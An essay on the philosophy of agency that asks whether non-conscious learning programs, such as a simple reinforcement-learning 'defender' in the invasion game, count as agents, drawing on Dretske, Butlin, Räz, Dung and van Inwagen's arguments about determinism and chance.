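# Whether learning programs that are not conscious are agents, and what "agency" would then mean

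## What a learning program is, and what the question asks

An agent, in the most general philosophical sense, is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Adult humans are agents on every account, and stones are agents on almost none. Learning programs, which change their behavior in response to its results, are harder to classify. They can come to do things that no programmer specified, yet hardly anyone believes that the simpler ones experience anything. Computer scientists routinely call these programs agents, but many philosophers refuse to, partly because the two disciplines define the word differently.

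### A program that learns to block a door

Even a very small program raises the question. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011) introduced a family of learning programs and illustrated it with a toy problem called the invasion game. An attacker and a defender stand face to face at one of a row of doors. Before moving to the next door on the left or right, the attacker shows an arrow. The defender, which is the program, then moves left or right. If it reaches the attacker's new door, it blocks the way and receives a reward; otherwise it receives nothing. The arrows have no meaning for the program at first. It would learn just as well from an attacker who pointed left before every move to the right, as long as the pattern lasted.

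The family takes its name, projective simulation, from a fuller version that runs through possible moves internally before making one. The basic learner doesn't do this. It stores one number, a weight, for each pair of sign and move, four in all. *Projective simulation for classical learning agents* (Mautner, Makmal and colleagues, 2013) gives the rule for using and updating these weights. Every weight starts at 1. When a sign appears, the program picks a move at random, and the probability of each move is its weight divided by the sum of the weights for that sign. If the move earns a reward, the program adds the reward, here 1, to the weight of the pair it has just used. The rule can also include forgetting, which pulls every weight part of the way back towards 1 in each round, but the arithmetic is simpler without it.

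Suppose the first sign is a left arrow. Both moves have weight 1, so each has probability 1/2. The program happens to go right and misses the attacker, and no weight changes. The left arrow comes up again, still at even odds, and this time the program goes left and blocks. The weight of "left arrow, go left" rises to 2 while that of "left arrow, go right" stays at 1, so the program will respond correctly to the next left arrow with probability 2/3. The weights for the right arrow have not changed. In general, after k rewards for a sign, the correct move has weight k + 1 and the wrong one has weight 1, so the probability of the correct move is (k + 1)/(k + 2). This is 9/10 after eight rewards. It approaches 1 but never reaches it, and even after 98 rewards the program has a 1 in 100 chance of going the wrong way. Learning is still quick, since on average the program makes fewer than three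 wrong moves in response to a given sign before its eighth reward for that sign.

Mautner and colleagues ran at least 10,000 copies at a time and recorded what share of them blocked the attacker in each round. That share rises smoothly over the rounds, while a single copy produces an irregular sequence of blocks and misses in which blocks gradually become more common.

A program's policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, that maps its inputs to its outputs. The basic learner's policy is the table of probabilities of each move given each sign. A reward is a feedback signal that makes an output more or less likely in future. A learning program is one whose later outputs depend on feedback about the results of its earlier ones. A defender with the correct answers built in would block every attack from the first round, but it would not be a learning program, because no result could change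 what it did next.

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of AI. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, defines reinforcement learning as learning which actions to take in which situations to get the most numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner the right action, so it has to find out by trying.

### What "conscious" means here

Nobody supposes that the basic learner feels anything. Two bags of counters, one for each arrow, could do its job. Each bag starts with one white counter, which stands for "go left", and one black one. Whenever an arrow appears, a counter is drawn from its bag to decide the move. The counter then goes back in the bag, and if the move succeeded, another of the same colour is added. After eight successful moves left, the left arrow's bag holds nine white counters and one black, which gives the same odds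 as the program.

"Emotion" and "reward" are technical terms here, though they may suggest feeling. In Briegel and De las Cuevas's fuller model, each "emotion" tag belongs to a step and, in the simplest case, has two possible values that record whether that step has recently brought a reward. In the invasion game, the reward is the number 1.

"Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a bag of counters. People also use "conscious" to mean being awake, keeping track of one's own states, or having information ready to report. A program could log its own errors and print a summary on request, but that would leave open whether it felt anything. The question here concerns only feeling, and is whether a thing like the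 defender can act, in some meaningful sense, without feeling anything.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Philosophical accounts of agency usually start from intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the modern version of this approach to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. Both held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description, and that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Suppose a woman turns on a light and alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. Alerting him is still her action, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which she did intentionally. Her reason for turning on the light consists of a goal (to see) and a belief about how to achieve it (that the switch works the lamp).

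Davidson added a claim about causes, and his work grew into what is now the standard theory. On this theory, a movement is an intentional action if the person's mental states (desires, beliefs and, for later writers, intentions) both make sense of it and cause it in the right way. Davidson's example of a climber shows why "in the right way" is needed. The climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement and would have explained it as an action, but he lost hold of the rope unintentionally.

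This is hard to apply to the defender. After eight rewards the weight of "left arrow, go left" is 9, but it is unclear whether that 9 is a belief that the attacker will go left, or what in the program would be the desire to stop him. Räz (2016) uses the same program as the test case in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* and grants that the model contains no representation of reasons or intentions. Most proponents of the standard theory think a system has beliefs only if it has internal states with the right content, and Davidson restricted beliefs further, to creatures with language. On either view the basic learner does not act. This follows whether or not it feels anything, because the theory requires beliefs and desires but does not specify whether they must be felt.

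Computing has a looser definition. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as" perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. The defender qualifies, with the arrow as its input and the move as its output. So do the version with the answers built in and the learner in its first round, before it has learned anything. Russell and Norvig accept that one could even view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when someone keys in "2 + 2", though they add that this would do little to help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems and don't claim that it divides the world into agents and non-agents.

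They do account for the difference that learning makes, but they call it autonomy. In their usage, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on what its designer knew beforehand instead of on what it has taken in itself. By that measure, the built-in defender has no autonomy and the learner gains some with every reward.

Sutton and Barto also use the word loosely. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, they call the "learner and decision maker" the agent, and explain in a footnote that they prefer this term to the engineers' "controller" because it is meaningful to more readers. Their agent also has a goal by definition, which is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The person who sets the task fixes that goal by deciding what earns a reward, and nothing inside the defender needs to represent it. Sutton and Barto therefore place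 the calculation of reward outside the agent.

Other definitions in computing require more. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven from the field. One, from 1997, requires that a system act "in pursuit of its own agenda". Another, from 2023, requires that its actions contribute consistently to goals over an extended period without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. The defender nearly meets the 2023 definition. The dispute is almost entirely about whether it has an agenda of its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own account does not require humanlike mental states.

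Chai and Railton (2025), a computer scientist and a philosopher, have tried to work across the divide by giving up on a single definition. *Agency in Humans and AI* describes agency as a profile of capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning and doing all this without outside control. Chai and Railton see little reason not to count a sponge larva that swims towards light, or a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, as agents, provided one remembers how limited they are. The basic learner would probably rank below the vacuum cleaner. Learning, for Chai and Railton, means revising expectations when they turn out to be wrong, and the defender has no expectations to revise. It adds 1 to a weight after a success, however likely that success was.

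The disciplines still disagree about agency. On 22 May 2026 the Canadian research consortium IVADO held a symposium on whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by "agency". Facal (2026) summarises the talks in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre of McGill University held that an agent in the philosopher's sense pursues ends of its own, whereas AI agents adapt and interact to achieve goals that somebody else assigned. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning at Humboldt University in Berlin, argued that such systems have a rudimentary version of what agency needs, but that designers specify their goals and draw the line between system and surroundings. Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal held that agency comes in degrees, that its signs include long-term planning and flexible behaviour, and that the kinds that matter for safety do not require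 consciousness. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, denied that current large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are agents in any meaningful sense, because in her view they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Maharaj and Hattiangadi could agree on everything a program did and still disagree about whether it was an agent, since Maharaj's signs are mostly features of behaviour and Hattiangadi looks to the states that produce it.

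### Four ways of treating something as an agent

Some of the disagreement disappears once we ask what a person would do differently after deciding that a program is an agent. They might act differently in at least four ways, and some of these changes could be justified even if others are not.

One is to predict the program by its goals. Anyone who knows that the defender is rewarded for blocking, and that it has had plenty of practice, can forecast its next move without looking at its weights. This commits the forecaster to very little, since the test is whether the forecasts are right often enough to be useful.

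Another is to credit events to the program, to say that the block was its doing and not just something that took place in it. If a shelf collapses and jams a door shut, the shelf is a cause of the door's staying closed, but nobody thinks that it kept anyone out in the way that a guard does. The question is whether the trained defender is more like the guard or more like the shelf. Minimal agency, as the question about learning programs needs the term, is what a system has if some of what it does counts as its own action in this sense, with no further claim that it reflects, answers for itself or feels. (The term has other uses. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, used it at the symposium for goal-directed behaviour combined with adaptive autonomy.)

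Holding a program responsible requires much more. A moral agent is a being that can have obligations to others and that others can fairly blame or praise. At the symposium Alexis Morin-Martel, drawing on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, said that ordinary social life depends on people treating one another as able to explain themselves, apologise and be called to account. It would be absurd to demand that the defender apologise for a missed block, even if one credits it with the blocks it made.

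Lastly, one might protect the program for its own sake. A moral patient is a being to which others can owe something for its own sake, as people owe it to a dog not to kick it, whoever owns the dog. Resetting the defender's four weights to 1 would erase everything it had learned. That might wrong the defender if it were a moral patient. Otherwise, only someone who wanted the door guarded could have a complaint.

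Familiar cases show that people can take one of these attitudes without the others. A newborn is a moral patient, but nobody considers it a moral agent. Courts hold companies liable for damage without supposing that a company can suffer. Chess players predict a chess program's moves by attributing goals to it, without considering its welfare. Facal reports that Sebo makes a related point: minimal agency may be enough for describing a wide range of living systems, while moral status and responsibility have more to do with richer kinds of agency, which involve beliefs and intentions or the ability to reflect on them. A person can therefore consistently treat a program as an agent for the purpose of prediction and reject the other attitudes. Most of the argument over learning programs that feel nothing is about credit, and about whether giving them credit also requires giving them responsibility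 or protection.

### The rival answers

One family of views holds that only a conscious system can act, and that things merely happen in any other. Another requires life or something close to it. Xabier Barandiaran, a philosopher at the University of the Basque Country, holds that an agent keeps itself in existence by interacting with its surroundings, so that some outcomes matter to it, and that present AI systems are intelligent but are not agents. A third view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Daniel Dennett, is that it is right to ascribe beliefs, goals and agency to a system when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. One objection to all these views, and to human agency as well, is that anything that merely obeys physical law cannot be the author of what it does. Räz starts from the defender itself and argues that agency requires control, that control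 has to come from learning, and that a program that has acquired its own policy by learning has taken a first, very modest step towards acting.

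## The case that learning from feedback makes a program an agent

The idea that learning turns movements into actions is older than Räz's paper. The philosopher Fred Dretske defended it from the 1980s onwards, as part of a theory of how thoughts cause behaviour. If his account of action is right, a program could act without feeling anything, because the account doesn't require feeling.

### Dretske's conditions and the defender

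For Dretske, an action is behaviour governed by thought, and he explained thought in terms modest enough for a bird to qualify. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reduces the account to three conditions that make an output an action:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
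3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some while exploring, finds them palatable, and from then on tends to peck when its visual system is in that state. The habit formed because the state coincided with the presence of red pellets, so the state now serves as an indicator of them. Dretske goes further and says that a bird in this state believes there are red pellets in front of it.

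The defender in the invasion game easily meets the first condition. A left arrow always puts it into the same internal state, and that state correlates with the attacker's moving left as long as he keeps to his pattern. The defender meets the second condition through practice, which raises the weight of "left arrow, go left" to 9 after eight rewards. If the program has a belief, Dretske's theory suggests that it is the state the arrow produces, with a content such as "the attacker is about to go left". The weight of 9 would then be the strength of the link between that belief and the move.

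The third condition is harder to notice because it holds automatically in the ordinary game. It fails if the attacker shows arrows at random, so that either move blocks him half the time. The program still collects rewards, and its weights still grow. Each reward makes the rewarded move more likely to be chosen, and so more likely to be rewarded again, which compounds early luck. After eight rewards for the left arrow, the weight of "go left" is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9. One copy of the program in nine therefore ends up with a 9 for going left and a 1 for going right, the same weights as a well-trained defender. Both would respond to the next left arrow with the same probabilities, but on Dretske's account only the well-trained one acts when it goes left, because what the arrow indicates played no part in forming the other's habit.

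Dretske would not have welcomed this application of his theory. Butlin points out that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible because, he argued, intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks in an earlier book.

### Learning to act for the sake of a later reward

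Butlin objects that too many programs meet the three conditions. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to every category, received the correct label, and adjusted its connections to make that label more likely next time. After training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and triggers the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but Butlin argues that it is no more an agent than a heart is, because both perform a function without pursuing a goal. *Content, intention, and explanation* raises the related objection that, even if Dretske can account for single pieces of behaviour, he has trouble with sequences whose parts make sense only as steps towards a goal.

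AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input and the outputs don't affect which input comes next. A reinforcement learner gets only a number, the reward, as feedback, and its actions usually affect its later inputs. An action that brings no reward itself can therefore lead to reward later. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score, often had to make moves that left the score unchanged in order to reach positions where it could score.

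DQN learned this with a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it computes an error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and moves the old estimate part of the way towards removing it. R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

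Suppose a program starts in a room with two exits. The left exit gives 1 point and ends the game. The right exit gives nothing but leads to a second room, where opening a box gives 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update removes half the error. The first time the program opens the box, the error is 10 and the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time it takes the right exit, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for that exit rises to 2.25. The estimate for the left exit can't exceed 1, so the program now rates the right exit higher. The 10 points have raised the estimate for a move that gives no points itself. If γ were 0, the estimate for the right exit would stay at 0, and the program would come to favor the left exit and its 1 point.

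On Butlin's definition, an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must be influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs, and must work towards more of some kind of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet is not an agent on this view, because its learning was not sensitive to instrumental value. Nor is a robot with a built-in route through a maze, because it never learned its instrumentally useful moves.

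The defender seems to fail too. As Mautner and colleagues describe the game, each round starts with both players at the same door, and the next arrow does not depend on where the defender went before, so no move can make a later round easier. The learning rule does not take later rewards into account either, since it adds each reward only to the pair of sign and move that has just earned it. *Multi-Excitation Projective Simulation with a Many-Body Physics Inspired Inductive Bias* (2024) compares learners of this family with Q-learning on a variant of the game, and so sets Q-learning's γ to 0 to match them. Butlin says that programs for "bandit" problems, where a learner must find the most rewarding of several options in an unchanging situation, are not generally agents. The invasion game adds signs to such a problem, but the defender cannot influence them.

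A program closely related to the defender has a better claim to be an agent. Räz describes work by Melnikov and colleagues (2014) on a projective simulation program in a maze with 46 open squares, where only reaching the goal brings a reward. Each time the program makes a move, that pair of square and move starts to "glow", and the glow fades with each further step. When the program reaches the goal, each pair gets a share of the reward in proportion to its remaining glow. If the glow halved at every step, the last move would get the full reward, the one before it half, and the first move of a 14-step route 1/8192. With a suitable rate of fading, the average number of steps to the goal fell from several hundred to about 15, close to the shortest possible 14. With no fading, every move of a long random walk got equal credit, and the program still needed 842 steps after 100 trials. The program's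 moves determine which square it faces next, and its learning rule takes advantage of that, so it appears to be an agent by Butlin's definition.

Butlin treats a language model that has learned only to predict the next word the same way as AlexNet. When the model is in use, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but in training its outputs never affected its inputs, so it could not learn to exploit the effect. He notes that some language models get further training by reinforcement, and under his definition these could count as agents if the training rewards whole sequences of outputs.

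Butlin explains how a history of learning from feedback could give a program a goal by comparing it to natural selection. On a common view in biology, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping made hearts spread. Natural selection preserves traits for their effects, and learning from feedback preserves behaviour for its effects. But something can persist because of its effects without having them as its function. A gas leak, for example, may persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not its function. Butlin therefore reserves goals for whole systems that record what followed their outputs and use the record to bring about more reward. *Learning and Selection* argues that many learning processes are not selection processes. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, but the defender's learning is one of the cases it fits best,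 because moves vary at random and the successful ones become more frequent. Whether a goal that came from somebody else's choice of reward is the program's own is a separate dispute.

### Searching ahead and acting for reasons

The Q-learner in the two rooms comes to prefer the right exit without representing what lies behind it. Other reinforcement learners build a model of their environment. R-Max, one of Butlin's examples, keeps one table of the states predicted to follow each action and another of the rewards predicted in each state. Before it moves, it works out the consequences of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first action in the best sequence.

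The difference shows when circumstances change. If a searching program's table of rewards is updated to show that the box is empty, the program will take the left exit at its next choice. The Q-learner will keep taking the right exit until enough unrewarded tries have lowered its estimates. Psychologists use a similar test on animals. They train an animal to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive away from the lever, and observe whether the animal presses less at once. If it does, its pressing depended on the value of the outcome and was not just a habit.

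Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, says that programs which search ahead with a model are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The searching program takes the right-hand exit because its model represents that exit as leading to the box, and its goal makes that a reason to go right. This comes much closer to the beliefs and desires that the standard theory requires than anything in the defender does.

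Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks this sets the bar too low. The brain also calculates the likely results of tiny muscle movements, using representations that nobody can reflect on or bring to mind, and few philosophers would call those calculations a person's reasons. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine freely with different aims and revise in the light of evidence, and if it can also examine its reasons and endorse or reject them. R-Max can combine and revise beliefs only in a very limited way, and it can't examine reasons at all. Butlin and Dung agree about what such programs do but differ over how much of human reasoning "for reasons" implies. Butlin requires only the weaker sense for minimal agency, and Dung doesn't mention feeling even in defining the stronger one.

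### Control acquired by learning

Räz gives a different argument for the view that learning from feedback makes a program an agent. He thinks agency requires control, and that a thing has control only if it owns the mechanism that produces its behaviour. It comes to own that mechanism, he says, by trying things and finding out what succeeds. He applies the same standard to people, who he thinks are not agents at birth but become agents as they learn.

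Räz supports this by comparing three programs that face the same attacker. The first has the correct answers built in and blocks every attack, but its designers settled everything it does. The second is merely a random generator and blocks half the attacks. The third is the defender after practice. Its probabilities came neither from the designers nor from chance, so Räz concludes that they are up to the program and is willing to call them its own very simple reasons. He does not extend this to the defender's first few rounds, when the designers' settings and the random source still account for every move.

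The change is gradual, which is easier to see if bags of counters replace the program. After eight rewards, eight of the ten counters in the left arrow's bag are there because of earlier successes, so each draw has a four in five chance of picking one of them.

In a further test, which Räz takes from Briegel and De las Cuevas, the signs reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. The hard-wired program goes from blocking every attack to blocking none, and stays there. The random program still blocks half. The learner, in a version that forgets a little each round, drops from over 90 per cent to under 10 per cent and then climbs back to its old level. Forgetting makes this recovery practical. Without it, a sign that has come up 125 times leaves a weight of about 120 on a move that is now wrong, and on average the sign would have to come up about 760 more times before the new correct move was equally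 likely. If every weight loses 2 per cent of its excess over 1 in each round, an unrewarded weight loses half its excess in 34 rounds. Forgetting also lowers the highest success rate the learner can reach while the signs stay the same.

Räz then considers a fourth program that also copes with the reversal. It tries one move for each sign, repeats it as long as it earns a reward, and switches after a miss. Räz grants that this program learns in a sense, but he denies that it has control, because its designers have told it what to do after every possible history. This is the weakest point in his argument, because the defender's designers have done the same, with probabilities in place of definite moves. Ignoring forgetting, after m successes with going left at a sign and n with going right, the defender goes left there with probability (m + 1)/(m + n + 2), so anyone could write out the whole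 table in advance. Both programs can be described either as a fixed rule applied to a growing record or as a policy that experience changes, but Räz describes the switching program in the first way and the defender in the second.

The two programs still differ in degree. Suppose the arrows are accurate only 80 per cent of the time. The switching program abandons a good move after every unlucky miss, and in the long run it blocks 68 per cent of attacks. The learner that does not forget favours the better move more and more, and its success rate approaches 80 per cent. The switching rule builds in its designers' assumption that a single miss means the sign has changed. The learner's rule depends less on its designers' expectations, so more of its eventual policy comes from its own record.

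The argument also doesn't show that a policy is up to the program just because it is neither up to the designers nor random. The policy might be up to the attacker. If he had pointed the wrong way before every move, the defender would have learned the opposite responses just as reliably. Räz's case for ownership is stronger for the maze program, the kind of learner that Butlin counts as an agent, than for the defender itself. The maze program's earlier moves determined which squares it reached and so what it could learn from, and since the maze has more than one shortest route, two copies can settle on different ones.

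### What the designer still fixes

Räz concedes that the designers choose the defender's possible moves, the layout of its memory and the learning rule, but he replies that a program can take over more of this work. In one of his examples, again from Melnikov and colleagues, arrows point in one of four directions and every arrow has a colour that has never appeared before. The basic learner treats each arrow as a new sign, so it can never use anything it has learned, and its success rate stays at one in four. An extended program learns the task by adding elements to its memory for what arrows have in common, such as "left, whatever the colour", and attaching weights to them. Räz concludes that in this setting the ability to generalise makes the difference between being an agent and not being one.

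The extension does let the program partly determine its own structure. But the designers supplied the categories of colour and direction, as Räz acknowledges, and they also wrote the rule for adding elements. A program that revised that rule would need another rule for revising it, so more flexibility makes the designers' contribution less direct but never removes it.

This would defeat the argument only if control required a system to have chosen everything about how it learns. No human meets that standard, since infants do not choose how their brains respond to success. A more reasonable test is how much of the particular policy the designers decided. Flexibility helps here, though only by degrees, because someone who writes a general rule for forming categories has decided less about the final behaviour than someone who writes the answers. Räz's version of the test has the odd consequence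 that whether something is an agent depends partly on where it is. He holds that a program that deliberates too slowly to learn anything before its surroundings change cannot act there, although the same program could act where things change more slowly.

### Feedback, models and degrees of agency

Some accounts emphasise feedback but do not require learning. Alex Flint's short essay *Feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, so that the device and its surroundings tend towards some target state from many starting points. A thermostat qualifies because turning on the heat changes the temperature it measures next, whereas a car that follows a fixed list of turns does not. A tree also qualifies because it regrows lost limbs and shifts its roots when the water moves, though as far as anyone knows it does not search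 through possible plans.

Feedback changes the rule the defender follows, whereas it changes only a thermostat's output. Without learning, the defender would have no feedback loop, since its moves do not affect the arrows. Flint's account therefore includes many systems that Räz and Butlin exclude, and "responds to feedback" is too loose a phrase to support the argument from learning. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) is, if anything, too strict. It requires every agent to have five things: standing intent, perception of its situation, appraisal of what matters, selection within constraints, and feedback with revision. A system that lacks any of these may optimise or respond, but does not count as an agent.

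Dung avoids a single threshold and describes agency along five dimensions. The table applies them to the trained defender.

| Dimension | What it covers | The trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in varied situations and despite disturbance | Minimal: the goal of blocking predicts its moves |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Some: it learned its responses but cannot develop new goals |
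| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | Low: it moves only in a simulated world |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value; looking further ahead | None |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | None |

On Dung's account, learning matters to autonomy and planning, but minimal goal-directedness is enough to make something an agent of some sort, and he finds such goal-directedness in all living things, including bacteria. He defines all five of his dimensions of agency without reference to consciousness, because consciousness is hard to investigate and a concept of agency independent of it can explain more. He leaves open whether a system could in fact score highly on all five and feel nothing. Someone who thinks action requires consciousness can accept the dimensions as useful measurements and still deny that they measure agency.

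Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, argues that the one essential property of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, or to represent what would happen if one took them. The definition is meant to cover artificial as well as natural agents. R-Max seems to qualify, since it compares the results of actions it has not taken. The defender has no such model, however many rewards it collects. If this is the right property, learning matters only as one way to get a model.

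### Behaviour that nobody learned

Animals do many things they never learned to do. *How not to identify innate behaviors* describes a test for such cases proposed by Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour. Experimenters raise a stickleback so that it cannot learn that rival males have red bellies, and then show it a red-bellied rival or a dummy. Lorenz concluded that if the fish fights as its species normally does, it has innate information about its rivals. Critics harshly attacked his concept of innateness, and his general theory of instinct collapsed, but *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* maintains that the fixed patterns of behaviour the theory was meant to explain are more or less real.

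If the stickleback's first attack is something the fish does, then learning is not necessary for action. Räz and Dretske have to say that the first attack is not yet an action, which is hard to believe when the fish picks out a rival and attacks it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the general objection to Dretske in 1991. He asked why, if an inner state, a feature of the world and a response have to fit together, it should matter whether learning, evolution or a designer made them fit.

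Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that the requirement needs more justification, and grants it to Dretske for the sake of argument. His reply shows that some further condition is needed, but not that it must be learning, because Davoody Beni's requirement would also exclude the thermostat and the plant. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) also sets learning aside in its account of the agency that underlies human decisions.

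Learning may still matter more for programs than for fish. The designers of a hard-wired defender intended each of its moves, so they are obvious candidates for the credit when it blocks an attack. Evolution has no intentions, so there is no designer to credit for a stickleback's attack. On this view, learning matters because it weakens the designers' claim to the credit, and only things with designers need to learn in order to get credit for what they do.

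Even among programs, learning is not the only way to produce behavior that the programmers did not foresee. A chess program that searches through positions using the rules its programmers gave it can find a move they did not foresee, without having learned anything. Butlin denies that such planners are agents, because they depend so heavily on what the programmer supplied. The programmers did write the search procedure and the rules of the game, but the defender's designers also wrote its learning rule. If the defender's unforeseen policy can still count as its own, it is hard to see why the chess program's unforeseen move could not.

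## The objection that a program only obeys physical law, and the dilemma it meets

Some people would deny that either the defender or the chess program is an agent, on the grounds that a program does what its code, inputs and hardware make it do. They say that nothing that happens in a program is its own doing, whether it learned its rules or got them from a programmer.

The objection looks strong when we follow a single move. The attacker shows a left arrow, which reaches the trained defender's computer as a pattern of voltages. The processor looks up two weights, 9 and 1, gets a number between 0 and 1 from a random-number routine, and outputs "left" if the number is below 0.9. The state of the circuits and the laws of physics account for each step, which seems to leave nothing for the defender to do. The defender's history of learning doesn't answer the objection, because each earlier change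 to a weight was also a physical step.

But the objection would apply to people too. When a human guard blocks a door, light reaches his eyes, neurons fire and muscles contract, and as far as anyone knows, those steps also obey physical law. Critics of the standard theory of action, which holds that beliefs and desires cause our movements, already make the same complaint about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that the theory reduces actions to mere happenings and leaves out the agent. The philosopher Alfred Mele replies that the human agent is the human being who acts, so looking for the agent among the mental states that cause the action is a mistake.

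The objection that a program only obeys physical law therefore faces a dilemma. If obeying physical law excludes agency, and people and cats are wholly physical, then they are not agents either, and the word applies to nothing. If obeying physical law does not exclude agency, then a program's obedience to it is no reason to deny that the program is an agent. This can be called the uselessness dilemma, because the first option seems to make the word useless.

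A determined sceptic will take the first option, and there are serious arguments for it. The best known come from the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who himself believes in free will.

### If the past settles everything

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at any moment, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Van Inwagen's consequence argument is meant to show that nobody in such a world could ever do anything other than what they do. As van Inwagen (2009) sets it out in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, it starts from the idea of an untouchable fact, one that no human being can do anything about or ever could have, whatever they knew and however lucky they were. It is an untouchable fact that 317 is a prime number, and that there were once dinosaurs. It is not an untouchable fact that a certain safe is locked, since a lucky guess at the combination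 would open it. The argument relies on one principle:

If p is an untouchable fact, and it is also an untouchable fact that if p then q, then q is an untouchable fact.

Let p be a complete description of the world ten million years ago, and let q be the statement that the guard blocks the door today. Nobody can do anything about p. If determinism is true, "if p then q" follows from the laws of nature, and nobody can do anything about those either. The principle then implies that nobody, including the guard, can do anything about q. The same reasoning applies to every other action.

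Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a determined world, must find a fault in this. One simple version of their view holds that an action is open to a person if they would do it if they chose to. Stepping aside is then open to a prison guard, even if events before his birth ensured that he would not choose to, but leaving is not open to the prisoner, who would stay locked in her cell even if she chose to leave. Van Inwagen answers that compatibilists must still either reject the principle, which he says looks impossible to deny, or claim that people can do something about the distant past or the laws. He admits that this is not conclusive. It once looked equally undeniable that a fly moving forward at 30 kilometres per hour inside an aircraft flying at 800 must be moving at exactly 830 relative to the ground, but according to special relativity the sum is very slightly wrong.

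A later version of the argument, in *Ginet's Principle* (van Inwagen, 2025), makes the assumptions easier to see. Van Inwagen considers all the ways the world might turn out if somebody did something they are able to do. He assumes that each of these possible worlds has the same laws of nature as the actual world and shares some momentary state with it. If determinism is true, only the actual world meets both conditions, so nothing that anyone is able to do would make the world turn out differently. He calls the two assumptions substantive metaphysical theses and does not expect to convert people who reject them. Someone might reject the second by holding that if the guard had stepped aside, the past would have been slightly different all the way back.

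If the argument succeeds, it shows only that the guard could not have done otherwise. The sceptic needs a further step to conclude that the guard did not block the door at all, and one of van Inwagen's own examples casts doubt on that step. John is deliberating about whether to leave a room, unaware that the door is locked. He is not free to leave, but if he decides to stay and sits down, his staying seems to be something he did, as it would not be if he had fainted. The sceptic can fairly reply that John could at least have tried the door, whereas in a determined world he could not have done even that. This reply keeps the example from refuting the further step, but it does not prove the step.

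### If some things happen by chance

According to van Inwagen, most physicists think that quantum mechanics has made determinism untenable, but he has a second argument that challenges agency even in a world with chance in it. *Thomist Libertarianism is Committed to Mysterianism* (Babakhanian, 2024) quotes it at length from a 2000 paper. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, nothing determines which she will do, and she tells the truth. A thousand times, God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in one minute before and lets it run again. Alice lies in some replays and tells the truth in others, and the proportion settles at some value, perhaps about half. Anyone watching would come to think that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance, and the original run was no different from the replays. Van Inwagen asks how we can say that she was able to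 do either if it was only by chance that she told the truth.

The defender illustrates this replay argument unusually clearly, because a programmer can make its moves either determined or left to chance. If its random numbers come from a source such as radioactive decay, a thousand replays of one round after eight rewards would produce about 900 moves to the left and 100 to the right. Most programs instead use a pseudo-random routine, which calculates numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value. With that routine, and no chance event elsewhere in the machine, all thousand replays would go the same way. Swapping the two sources would make no visible difference to how well the defender plays, so it would be strange if the swap could turn an agent into a non-agent. The sceptic does not have to claim that it could, because he has an argument against agency in either case.

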